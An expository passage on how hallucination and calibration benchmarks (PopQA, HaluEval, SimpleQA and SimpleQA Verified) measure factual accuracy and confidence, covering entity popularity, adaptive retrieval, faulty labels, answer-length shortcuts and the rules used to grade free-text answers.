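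Mallen and colleagues took low accuracy on obscure subjects as a sign that models had not memorised the facts. For a leading model, a wrong answer on PopQA may instead mean that the model had stored the fact but didn't recall it. Reasoning makes a right answer more likely, so confidence measured without reasoning is a poor guide to accuracy with it.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 entities into three levels of popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about each. GPT-5.4's recall of known facts was 0.34 at the two lower levels and 0.47 at the highest, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed near 0.09 at all three. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts with more than one documented answer. The three strongest models almost always gave at least one of the documented answers, but even the best, Kimi K3, gave all of them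 only 52% of the time. PopQA would miss these incomplete answers because it would count a single matching answer as correct.

### Popularity as a check on confidence

Page views are useful for studying calibration because they don't come from the model. A researcher can look them up before the model answers and use them to predict roughly how often it will be right. If accuracy falls steeply from famous subjects to obscure ones while confidence barely changes, the model is not lowering its confidence enough on obscure subjects.

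Overall calibration can hide errors that depend on a subject's popularity. Suppose GPT-3 had given 35% confidence to every PopQA answer in 2022. Its average confidence would have matched its overall accuracy, so its expected calibration error would have been 0. But it would have been overconfident by 16 points on the 4,000 least popular questions and underconfident by about 6 on the others. Sorting the answers by popularity would reveal both errors, but sorting them by confidence would not, because every answer would have the same confidence.

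Confidence seems to depend more on the answer a model gives than on the subject of the question. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested six models on questions about film directors, singers and basketball players' birthplaces. They measured confidence as the average probability a model assigned to the words of its answer, and an entity's popularity as the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia pages that mention both the subject and the model's answer.

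For films and songs, these joint appearances were usually the best predictor of confidence. Controlling for the other two measures, the researchers found correlations of 0.17 to 0.61, compared with 0.04 to 0.15 for the subject's popularity. The pattern also held for wrong answers. When ChatGPT named the wrong performer of a song, the correlation between joint appearances and its confidence was 0.66. About 40–70% of its wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were more popular than the right ones. A model that doesn't know who directed an obscure film may name a famous director, whose fame can make the guess look like something the model knows.

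The basketball questions did not follow this pattern. Players and their birthplaces seldom appear together on Wikipedia, and the correlation with joint appearances was close to zero for two of the three models tested. The finding may still apply beyond free-text answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that in multiple-choice questions, models stayed confident when they picked very popular options, even though their accuracy fell sharply.

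Ni and colleagues then used the popularity measures to correct the models' confidence. Mean confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. The drop in calibration error doesn't show that popularity was needed, because rescaling confidence alone can reduce it as much. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) cut the error on PopQA from 0.618 to 0.029 without using popularity, by replacing each stated confidence with a value fitted to the model's accuracy on separate questions. Ni and colleagues' score for how well confidence matched the correctness of each answer also rose, from 77% to 84%. This is better evidence that popularity helped, although rescaling may explain part of the rise.

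### When a search helps and when it misleads

Mallen and colleagues also used popularity to decide when a model should search. This table gives the full results of their comparison of GPT-3 with and without a Wikipedia paragraph, which a search program called Contriever supplied:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | 24% | 10% | 34% |
| **Wrong alone** | 17% | 49% | 66% |
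| **Total** | 41% | 59% | 100% |

Searching for every question raised accuracy from 34% to 41%. The model answered 24% of questions correctly both with and without searching, 17% only with searching, and 10% only without it. Choosing the better answer for each question would therefore give 51% accuracy, ten points more than always searching.

The quality of the retrieved paragraph explains most of the difference. The paragraph contained an accepted answer for 88% of the questions that GPT-3 got right only with search, but for only 14% of those it got right only without search. One can calculate from these shares that when GPT-3 was right on its own and the paragraph lacked the answer, as happened on about 13% of all questions, it changed to a wrong answer roughly two-thirds of the time. For example, GPT-3 correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of the film *Black* on its own,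 but answered wrongly when the search returned an article about a director called Noel Black.

Mallen and colleagues' method, Adaptive Retrieval, searches only when the subject's page views fall below a threshold. Each relation has its own threshold, because models answer some kinds of question more accurately than others. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on 75% of the questions, tested them on the other 25%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

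The best version reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. For popular subjects, GPT-3 first wrote its own background paragraph, a technique called GenRead, and for the others it used Contriever. GenRead can correct answers that GPT-3 gets wrong on its own, so the 51% ceiling for choosing between the table's two columns of answers does not apply to this combination.

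Adaptive Retrieval also cut the cost of running GPT-3 by up to half, because it lengthened the input with a retrieved paragraph for only some questions. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little, because they answered so few questions correctly without a search that the best thresholds triggered one almost every time.

### Using confidence to decide when to search

A popularity threshold gives the same decision for two subjects with equal page views, even if the model knows one and not the other. The model's own confidence could in principle distinguish them. Let $k$ be the chance that the model is right alone, $r$ the chance that it is right after a search, and $c$ the cost of searching, in the same units. A search is then worthwhile when

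$$r - k > c$$

Suppose $r$ is 45% and each search carries a penalty equal to 5 points of accuracy. The model should then search whenever its true chance of being right without searching is below 40%. If it states 90% confidence but is right only 30% of the time, it will skip a search it should make. *Calibrate-Then-Act* therefore corrects stated confidence on PopQA, so that a model can weigh the benefit of a search against the penalty.

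The error that it corrected, 0.618, is not unusual in size. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence on PopQA had an average expected calibration error of 0.59 for ordinary instruction-following models and 0.71 for reasoning models. Stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.68. The probability that the models assigned to their answers separated them better, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.88.

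Predicting whether a search will help is harder than predicting whether an answer is right. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026), which covers about 9,000 question-model pairs, low stated confidence predicted a benefit from searching with an AUROC of 0.628. The 2022 table suggests that even perfect self-knowledge would not do much better. If GPT-3 had searched exactly when its own answer was wrong, it would have searched on 66% of the questions, and the search would have helped on only 17% of all questions. The AUROC for predicting that benefit would have been about 0.70, because GPT-3's errors don't show whether Contriever would find the answer.

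Such a model would still reach 51%, because it would keep every answer it had right and search for the rest. The useless searches would add expense and delay but wouldn't lower accuracy. So if searches are cheap and fast, confidence is more useful for deciding when to search than its ability to predict whether a search will help would suggest.

Simple estimates of a model's uncertainty may be enough to decide when to search. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) cites a comparison of 35 methods in which such estimates often matched more complex systems in answer quality and were more efficient. But the savings depend on the questions. In *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), nine uncertainty methods averaged between 0.91 and 1.00 searches per question on three sets that need several facts per answer, so they almost always triggered a search. Popularity remains an alternative that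 takes little computation, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) still includes it as a simple trigger for searching.

### Faults in the questions

PopQA's templates don't specify what kind of thing the subject is. "What genre is Gold?" refers to a 1934 German film, and "What is Paris's occupation?" refers to an actor whose page has 126 monthly views, according to *ballast evalsets*. The expected answer to "What sport does Bryan Schmidt play?" is ice hockey, but there is also an Argentine footballer with that name. A model that answers correctly about the footballer appears ignorant, and also overconfident if it is sure of its answer.

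Ambiguous names probably exaggerate the popularity gap, since a model is more likely to take "Paris" for the city than for the actor, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Mallen and colleagues also tested the models on EntityQuestions, an older set of Wikidata questions, and kept only the 82% whose subject name matched a single Wikidata entry. Larger models again improved mostly on the popular subjects.

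Some true answers are missing from Wikidata. For the producer of the film *The Faculty*, the only accepted answer is Robert Rodriguez. GPT-3 named Elizabeth Avellan and Rodriguez when it answered alone, but only Avellan after a search, so the question counts as one where search turned a right answer into a wrong one. If Avellan did produce the film, the shorter answer was also correct. Other entries are at the wrong level of detail. For "In what city was Georg Baumann born?", the accepted answers are "Russian Empire" and other names for Russia, so a model that gives the right city is marked wrong. *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2024) found the same two problems in its own Wikidata questions and reports that many right answers were marked wrong because alternative names were missing. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct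 Answers* (2026) found incomplete or inconsistent entries even after removing obscure subjects, so restricting PopQA to famous subjects would not solve the problem.

Models can also be right without knowing the fact. A person's name often suggests a country, and red is a good guess for almost any PopQA question about colour. For relations such as country and sport, accuracy was often high and had little connection with popularity, which suggests that models were guessing. A model that has 50% confidence in such guesses may be perfectly calibrated, but its right answers are not evidence that it knows the facts. Researchers can check for this by scoring each relation separately and comparing the model with a rule that always gives the relation's most common answer.

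*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) points out that page views change over time. PopQA's page-view figures are at least four years old, and the official description of the data, the *Dataset Card for PopQA* by akariasai, doesn't give the month they come from. This matters little for a broad comparison, because even a tenfold change would leave most subjects with a few dozen views far below Edgar Allan Poe. It matters more for Adaptive Retrieval, where a small change can move a subject across the threshold.

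A more basic limitation is that page views measure what people read, not what a model saw in training. *LMEnt* (2025) therefore also sorts PopQA results by how often each fact appears in the training data, which is possible only for models whose data are public. Another substitute is to count how often a fact's subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences written by Llama 3.1 8B and found that 24% were true when this count was zero, compared with 81% when it was at least 20. However, the count requires an answer, whereas page views can be looked up from the question alone.

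Mallen and colleagues tried several wordings of the templates and found that the results changed little. But they asked every question in the same direction, from the subject to the object. Calderon and colleagues found that models do worse on reversed questions, even when they can pick the right answer from a list. A correct reply to "Who is the author of The Sea?" is therefore weak evidence that a model could name the novel from a description of it and its author.

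## HaluEval: judging whether a given text is false

On HaluEval, the model only judges whether a finished text is false, so the test needs thousands of false texts. Li and colleagues got 30,000 by asking ChatGPT to write falsehoods on purpose. Because the model doesn't write its own answer, a right answer can't be marked wrong for using a synonym missing from the accepted answers, as can happen on SimpleQA and PopQA.

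### How ChatGPT wrote the false texts

The researchers took 10,000 items from each of three existing datasets. HotpotQA has questions with supporting facts from Wikipedia, OpenDialKG has conversations about topics such as films, and CNN/Daily Mail has news articles with summaries. Each item already had a true answer, reply or summary, so ChatGPT only had to write a false one.

ChatGPT's instructions described several ways for a text to be false. An answer could contradict the facts, be based on a misreading of the question, be too general or too specific, or draw a conclusion that the facts don't support. In a conversation, ChatGPT replaced one name with another. One example changes the director of *The Dark Knight* from Christopher Nolan to Steven Spielberg. A summary could also be false by claiming more than its article. In one example, the article quotes an inspector who thinks the owners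 of a chameleon may have released it, but the summary states as fact that they abandoned and neglected it.

One example about a road in Kentucky appears at every stage of the question-answering part. It includes the facts that U.S. Highway 60 leads to Zilpo Road and is also the historic Midland Trail, and a question about which highway fits both descriptions. The right answer is "U.S. Highway 60", and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT read this example, then received a new question with its facts and right answer, and wrote a false answer. It did this twice for each question, once after reading all the instructions in a single message and once after receiving them step by step in a conversation.

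ChatGPT then chose between its two false answers. Its instructions gave the same two highways as an example, with Highway 60 as the better choice, and told it to pick the "best and correct answer" from the new pair. The more plausible false answer went into HaluEval. Highway 60 also appears in the instructions for the model under test, as an example of an answer that should be judged "No", meaning it contains no hallucination.

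Choosing the more plausible answer makes the test harder, but if one of the two attempts happened to be true, ChatGPT would probably choose it, and HaluEval would then record a true answer as a hallucination. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the generated texts still need quality control.

### The replies that people labelled

For the other part of HaluEval, ChatGPT answered ordinary requests without being told to write falsehoods. The requests came from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions for training language models. ChatGPT answered each request three times, and the researchers kept the 5,000 requests whose replies differed most, because earlier work had linked such differences to hallucination. People found hallucinations in 977 of the replies, or 19.5%. The share over all 52,000 requests was probably lower, because the researchers had selected requests on which ChatGPT was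 likely to hallucinate, though Li and colleagues present the 19.5% as a sign of how often it does so.

Three people labelled each reply, and the majority decided. They looked for content that was false, irrelevant or impossible to verify. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the share of label pairs that agree and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. The result was 0.811. With hallucinations in about a fifth of the replies, $P_e$ is about 0.69, so two labellers agreed on roughly 94% of replies.

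Part of this agreement comes from the choice of labellers. The researchers tested a larger group and hired the thirty people whose labels best matched their own. The kappa therefore shows that the labellers applied one standard consistently, but they could still have missed the same false claims, especially in technical replies.

### The scores of 2023

For each generated item, the researchers picked either the true or the false text at random and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination. Always answering "No" would therefore be right about half the time. On the labelled replies, it would be right 80.5% of the time, because 19.5% of them contain a hallucination.

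| Model | Questions | Conversations | Summaries | Labelled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62.6% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude 2 | 69.8% | 64.7% | 57.8% | 75.0% |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 60.8% | 47.8% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3 | 49.2% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 72.7% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 49.6% | 44.0% | 49.6% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 60.3% | 46.4% | 45.6% | 19.5% |
| Alpaca (7B) | 6.7% | 17.6% | 20.6% | 9.5% |
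| Always "No" | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 80.5% |

None of the eleven models in the full table did better on the labelled replies than a model that always said "No" would. Llama 2 and Vicuna scored close to 19.5%, the score for always saying "Yes". Alpaca did far worse than guessing on every task, so many of its replies were probably neither "Yes" nor "No". Li and colleagues suggest that the models did badly because the false texts closely resemble the true ones, which could explain a score of 50% but not one of 7%.

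ChatGPT's result on the labelled replies is also uncertain. The first table gives its score as 79.44%, but a second table, about ways to help ChatGPT, gives its score without help as 86.22%. Its other three scores are the same in both tables, and Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. The higher score is almost six points better than always answering "No", while the lower one is a point worse.

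The second table also shows that ChatGPT's accuracy on question answering rose from 62.59% to 76.83% when the researchers put facts from Wikipedia next to the question. With the facts supplied, the task tests reading rather than recall, so the two scores measure different abilities. Asking ChatGPT to write out its reasoning lowered its question-answering accuracy from 62.59% to 59.58%, but raised its accuracy from 58.53% to 61.21% on summaries, where the model can compare two texts step by step.

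*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform for testing model safety, still uses plain accuracy on HaluEval, averaging it with results from SimpleQA and three other tests to get one hallucination score. A model that replied "No" to everything would get about 50% on HaluEval's generated texts and close to 0% on SimpleQA, so equal scores on the two tests do not indicate equal ability.

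### Missed hallucinations and false alarms

A model can get a low score because it cannot tell true texts from false ones, or because it answers "No" too readily. Li and colleagues counted 3,109 hallucinated answers that ChatGPT failed to recognise. Its accuracy of 62.59% on 10,000 questions means it made about 3,741 errors, so in the remaining 632 it must have rejected a true answer. If about half the answers were false, ChatGPT missed 62% of the false answers and rejected 13% of the true ones.

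The same calculation works for the other two tasks. To separate ability from a leaning towards one verdict, psychologists use a measure called $d'$:

$$d' = z(\text{share of false texts caught}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that cannot tell true texts from false ones has a $d'$ of 0, whichever verdict it gives more often.

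| Task | Accuracy | False texts missed | True texts rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 62.6% | 62% | 13% | 0.83 |
| Conversations | 72.4% | 18% | 37% | 1.24 |
| Summaries | 58.5% | 77% | 6% | 0.84 |

ChatGPT's accuracy was four points higher on questions than on summaries, but its $d'$ was almost the same. It seems to have been about equally good at both tasks but to have said "No" more often to summaries. If the usual assumption of two normal curves with equal spread holds, it would have scored about 66% on each without a bias towards "Yes" or "No". On conversations, it was biased towards "Yes".

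These rates are rough because some of the counts behind them conflict. Li and colleagues list 3,106 missed summaries of one type but elsewhere list only 2,614 generated summaries of that type, so at least one number must be wrong.

Newer models with equal scores can also make opposite errors. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 2,675 responses from another dataset, RAGTruth, where the model must find claims that the source text does not support. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated responses caught and the share of sound responses accepted, so a constant "No" gets 50% however rare hallucinations are. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider, a model that returns only a verdict with probabilities, both scored about 82.7%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated responses and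 wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones, while Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

Someone who checks medical advice might prefer GPT-6 Sol, because a missed error can do more harm than an unnecessary check. Perplexity Decider might be better for a filter that deletes text automatically. Balanced accuracy alone does not show this difference, so reports of HaluEval results should give both error rates.

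### Newer models and faulty labels

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large comparison on HaluEval, by researchers who did not create the benchmark. The researchers had each model judge the true and false answers to 1,500 HaluEval questions separately, with the evidence provided. Their scores are therefore more comparable to ChatGPT's 76.83% with supplied facts than to its 62.59% without them, although the instructions and the sample of questions differ.

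| Model | Accuracy with evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | 76.8% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 86.5% | *JEV-as-a-Judge* |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 89.5% | *JEV-as-a-Judge* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 87.4% | *JEV-as-a-Judge* |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | 87.6% | *JEV-as-a-Judge* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 89.9% | *JEV-as-a-Judge* |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 88.4% | *JEV-as-a-Judge* |

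GPT-6 Astra still leaned towards accepting answers. It accepted 97.1% of the true ones but rejected only 79.6% of those labelled "hallucinated". It may overlook subtle errors, or many of the "hallucinated" answers it accepted may be true.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* provides good evidence for the second explanation. The researchers searched a sample of 240 answers for those where GPT-6 Astra or JEV, a cheaper model that returns only a verdict with probabilities, disagreed with the stored label. One researcher then checked these answers without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. Both models had disagreed with the label on 26 answers, and the evidence did not support the label for 24 of them. Correcting the labels reduced GPT-6 Astra's errors from 32 to 4 and raised its accuracy from 86.7% to 98.3%.

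The corrected accuracy may be slightly too high. The check covered few of the answers on which both models agreed with the label, so it could have missed errors that the models shared with the benchmark. Even so, it showed that at least 28 of the 240 labels (about 12%) were wrong, compared with an estimated 3% for SimpleQA.

If 12% of the labels are wrong throughout this part of HaluEval, a perfect judge would score about 88%. The strongest models already score about that, within the margin of error of a sample of 240. Small differences between their scores are therefore poor evidence of which one recognises hallucinations better.

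The other parts leave more room for improvement. On 400 summaries, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 and JEV each agreed with about 69–70% of the labels. On 200 human-labelled ChatGPT replies, half of them with hallucinations, they agreed with 54.0%, 56.0% and 53.5% of the labels respectively. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error with 200 replies is about seven points, so none of these three results is clearly better than guessing.

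The balanced sample gives no advantage to a model that always says "No", which explains much of the difference from ChatGPT's 79.44% in 2023. The models had no reference text for these replies, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. They may also have disagreed with the labellers about what counts as a hallucination, since the labellers could apply that label to a reply that was irrelevant or hard to verify. The human check in *JEV-as-a-Judge* did not cover these replies, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from faulty labels.

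### Length as a clue

The instructions allowed false answers to be about five words longer than the true ones. Many true answers in HotpotQA are only a name or a date, so five extra words can double or triple their length. Labelling every answer of more than 27 characters a hallucination is correct for 93.3% of the question-answering items. The best length rules for the other two generated tasks are correct for 83% and 67%. Testing each cut-off on the same items used to choose it inflates these figures only a little, because there is one number to fit and thousands of items.

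For question answering, this rule scores higher than every model in the table above, even though those models had access to the evidence. It works by detecting which instructions produced an answer. If ChatGPT is told to write a false answer but writes a longer version of the true one, HaluEval still labels that answer a hallucination. The length rule does too, so a model that correctly accepts the answer is marked wrong while the rule is marked right.

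Length may also mislead researchers about hallucination in general. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, including in HaluEval, and suggests a fundamental link between verbosity and hallucination. HaluEval adds little support for this link, because the extra length can come from the instructions ChatGPT followed.

Answer length is a clue even in the test's instructions. Li and colleagues give two example answers in the question-answering prompt. The answer marked "No" is "U.S. Highway 60", while the one marked "Yes" is 22 words about the lengths of two canals.

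ChatGPT showed little sign of using length as a clue in 2023. If it had relied on length, it would have scored far above 62.59%. A detector trained on HaluEval is more likely to rely on it, because training rewards anything that predicts the label. Testing such a detector on true and false answers of equal length would show whether it has learned anything else.

### What confidence in a verdict means

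In a closed-book test such as SimpleQA, 5% confidence in the model's own answer indicates that it probably lacks the relevant knowledge, whereas on HaluEval, 5% confidence in a given answer can indicate that the model has that knowledge. For example, a model that has learned that a Conservative opened the Royal Spa Centre should give "Labour Party" a very low probability of being right. If the model has no relevant information, and half the answers in the test are true, it should give a probability of about 50%.

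Researchers therefore have to specify which probability they mean. Michael and colleagues use the probability that the given answer is right. Liu and colleagues and *JEV-as-a-Judge* use the probability of the verdict the model chose. If $p$ is the probability that a text is hallucinated, this is

$$c = \max(p,\,1-p)$$

which can never fall below 50%. A model that gives "Labour Party" a 5% chance of being right therefore has 95% confidence in its verdict that the answer is false.

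Michael and colleagues measured calibration on 1,790 HaluEval answers after removing items for which at least one model gave no usable reply. They report the same "accuracy", 52.1%, for all eleven models because this figure is the share of the given answers that were right, not a measure of how well the models judged them.

| Model | Mean confidence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 53.8% | 0.02 |
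| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 59.9% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.1% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 88.7% | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7% | 0.45 |

o3 looks almost perfectly calibrated, but so would a model that gave 52.1% to every answer. Michael and colleagues don't report AUROC, so the table doesn't show how well o3's confidence separated the true answers from the false ones.

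The result for Claude Sonnet 4 is easier to interpret. Its mean confidence was 95.7%, so even if it gave every true answer 100%, its confidence in the false ones must have averaged at least 91%. It had a passage with the relevant facts, so it should have rejected many of them.

The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. It told each model that it had already answered the question and asked for its confidence in its "old answer", though every answer came from ChatGPT or the HotpotQA dataset. It also told the model not to change that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 may have trusted the texts because the prompt described them as its own. This would also explain why it was underconfident on a reading test where it chose the answers itself, with 82.6% confidence and 98.8% accuracy. Rerunning HaluEval without the false claim of authorship would show how much the wording matters.

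Faulty labels can also change which model looks better calibrated. *JEV-as-a-Judge* uses a version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for both possible verdicts, so its values are twice those of the single-probability version. On all 3,000 answers, JEV scored 0.196 and GPT-6 Astra 0.213, where lower is better. On the 240 answers with corrected labels, JEV scored 0.062 and GPT-6 Astra 0.032. GPT-6 Astra had looked worse because it assigned high probabilities to many correct verdicts that were counted as errors under the stored labels.

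The same paper found that confidence was much less reliable on the labelled ChatGPT replies. GPT-5.4 agreed with 56% of the labels, but its average confidence in its verdicts was 96%. Its Brier score was 0.818, worse than the 0.5 a model would get by always giving each verdict 50%. JEV's confidence did not separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.498. These results suggest that the models were badly overconfident when judging another model's prose, but they overstate the problem if many of the labels are faulty.

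Even perfect calibration on such a test would not show that a model knows its own limits. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers after being given the right answer and told to write a wrong one. A model that errs on SimpleQA usually lacks the fact or has learned a false one. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre belonged to the Labour Party. It will give that answer when asked and accept it when judging, but it may still catch thousands of other falsehoods in HaluEval about subjects it knows well.

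A judge also has an answer to compare with what it knows, which can make the task easier. A model may fail to recall "Conservative" but still recognise that "Labour Party" is wrong. A plausible name can also persuade a model that would otherwise have said it did not know. To learn about a model's limits, researchers need its confidence in answers it produces without hints from the test.

Two later benchmarks come closer to this. HaluEval 2.0 tests models on factual questions in fields such as biomedicine and finance and checks the claims in their replies. HaluEval-Wild uses difficult requests from real conversations with chatbots. Both score text written by the model under test, so they measure how often it hallucinates. To study calibration with them, researchers would still have to collect the model's confidence in each reply or claim.

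## Grading free-text answers

On PopQA and SimpleQA, unlike HaluEval, the model writes its own answer, so a grader has to decide whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. A grading mistake changes the measured accuracy and therefore the gap between accuracy and confidence.

### Text matching in PopQA

*When Not to Trust Language Models* grades a PopQA reply as correct if it contains an accepted answer. A few lines of code can apply this rule to every question, and the same reply always gets the same grade. The rule also lets the model answer in full sentences. For George Rankin's occupation, both "politician" and "He worked as a politician" are correct.

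But the rule ignores the rest of the reply, so some wrong answers pass. If the accepted answer is "politician", then "He was a lawyer, a painter or a politician" counts as correct even though it is a list of guesses, and so does "He was never a politician". A short accepted answer can also match part of another word. If the accepted colour is "red", "It is covered in white paint" passes because "covered" ends in "red".

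The rule also marks some correct answers wrong. "He sat in parliament for years" implies that Rankin was a politician, but it contains neither "politician" nor "political leader". A longer list of synonyms would catch more paraphrases, but no list can include them all. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that comparison with stored answers can also miss correct replies that are less specific or give only some of several right answers.

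False passes and false fails affect measured calibration differently. A model that lists several guesses is probably unsure, so false passes tend to make it look underconfident when its confidence is low. False fails matter most when confidence is high, because nearly every answer may be right and each false fail looks like a confident error.

### Three grades in SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues define the three grades that SimpleQA's ChatGPT grader can give as follows:

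- **Correct:** the reply contains the whole stored answer and doesn't contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the reply contradicts the stored answer, even if it does so tentatively.
- **Not attempted:** the reply doesn't give the whole stored answer, but doesn't contradict it either.

SimpleQA's example question is which Dutch player scored a goal in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The table compares SimpleQA's grades for replies to this question with the grades PopQA's rule gives the same replies.

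| Reply | PopQA's rule | SimpleQA's grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | Correct | Correct |
| "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" | Correct | Correct |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | Wrong | Incorrect |
| "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | Correct | Incorrect |
| "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" | Correct | Incorrect |
| "I don't know the answer to that question" | Wrong | Not attempted |

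The grader's instructions include harder cases about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. "Malia" alone is incorrect. A reply that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other child is "not attempted". A reply that gives no names but includes the claim that Obama has three children is incorrect, because he has two. The grade therefore depends on every claim in the reply, including claims the question didn't ask for.

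The instructions on numbers are inconsistent. A number must be correct to the last significant figure of the stored answer, so "113k" is incorrect when the stored answer is "120k". But an example meant to show that a reply may leave out the unit accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres, which is incorrect under that rule. The grade for such a reply therefore depends on whether the grader follows the rule or the example.

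Wei and colleagues checked the grader's accuracy only informally. They read 100 replies with each of the three grades and disagreed with two of the 300 grades. With a sample of that size, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be between 0.1% and 2.4%.

When most answers are right, even a grader with a low error rate can produce a large share of the apparent mistakes. In OpenAI's check with a third trainer, the grader wrongly rejected 15 answers, only 1.6% of the trainer's right answers. But these made up 27% of all the answers it marked incorrect, because the trainer made so few real mistakes. If a model got only 10% of the questions right, the same error rate would account for about 0.2% of its "incorrect" grades. A strong model's most confident answers are closer in accuracy to the trainer's, so many of their apparent errors may be grading errors.

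### Replies that confused the grader

Haas and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the grader while preparing SimpleQA Verified. They collected replies from several models and had the grader mark each one ten times, with its randomness set high. They then read the replies whose ten grades disagreed most. This method can't find a mistake that the grader makes every time, because all ten grades would agree.

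Some of these replies gave the right answer with extra information. One correctly named Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam from February to May 1949 but added that he had stayed until May 1950, which corrects an assumption in the question without changing the answer. Other replies gave approximate numbers. One model calculated from a rate of three stars a minute that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 an hour, while the stored answer is 200.

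The grader also had trouble classifying some replies as attempts or non-attempts. Asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, a model replied that it could find no such player in the major databases. Another model, asked how many years Burt had worked in his department in the series *Severance*, replied that the show doesn't give a number, though the stored answer is seven. Neither reply gives an answer, but both make a claim that may be false. The grade affects calibration because an "incorrect" reply counts as an error, while a "not attempted" reply is excluded from the set of attempted answers.

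### The revised grader

In SimpleQA Verified, the acceptable ranges that Haas and colleagues added to numeric answers replace the rule about significant figures. Their width depends on the kind of number:

| Kind of answer | Usual tolerance | Share of numeric answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50 and other exact quantities | None | 44% |
| Quantities from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% either way | 42% |
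| Quantities above 10,000 | About 5% either way | 6% |
| Codes, identifiers and faulty entries | No range | 8% |

For example, the stored number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so a reply of 8,333 changed from incorrect to correct. A 1% tolerance around Cannon's 200 stars would run from 198 to 202, so 180 would still be wrong.

A wide range of acceptable answers can make a model look underconfident. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The stored answer is 2,111,578, but the acceptable range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. A model might be nearly certain that its figure is roughly right but have little confidence that it is exact. If it reports the lower confidence, it will look underconfident, because the grader will probably mark its answer correct. Researchers who ask a model for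 its confidence should therefore tell it how close its answer has to be.

The new instructions also tell the grader to judge only the part of the reply that answers the question and to ignore extra information unless it contradicts the stored answer. The instructions include more examples of indirect refusals, such as a reply claiming that no information was found.

The revised instructions also changed how hedged lists are graded. One example reply suggests "Malia and Sasha", "Malia and Jackie" or "Joey and Malia" without choosing between them. Such a reply counted as incorrect under the original instructions but counts as "not attempted" under the revised ones. If the model mentions several candidates but finally commits to one, the grader judges that one. Counting uncommitted lists as "not attempted" can raise a model's accuracy on attempted questions even if its replies stay the same,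 so a fair comparison of two models needs the same grading instructions for both.

### How word overlap flattered hallucination detectors

Some graders measure how many words the reply shares with the stored answer. *The Illusion of Progress* examines one called ROUGE-L, which researchers often use to test hallucination detectors (methods that predict which of a model's answers are false). ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. If $P$ is the share of the reply's words in that sequence and $R$ is the share of the stored answer's words, the score is

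$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and in this paper a reply needs a score of about 0.3 to pass. A right reply of $n$ words to a question with a one-word answer has $R = 1$ and $P = 1/n$, so its score is $2/(n+1)$. It therefore fails once it has six words or more.

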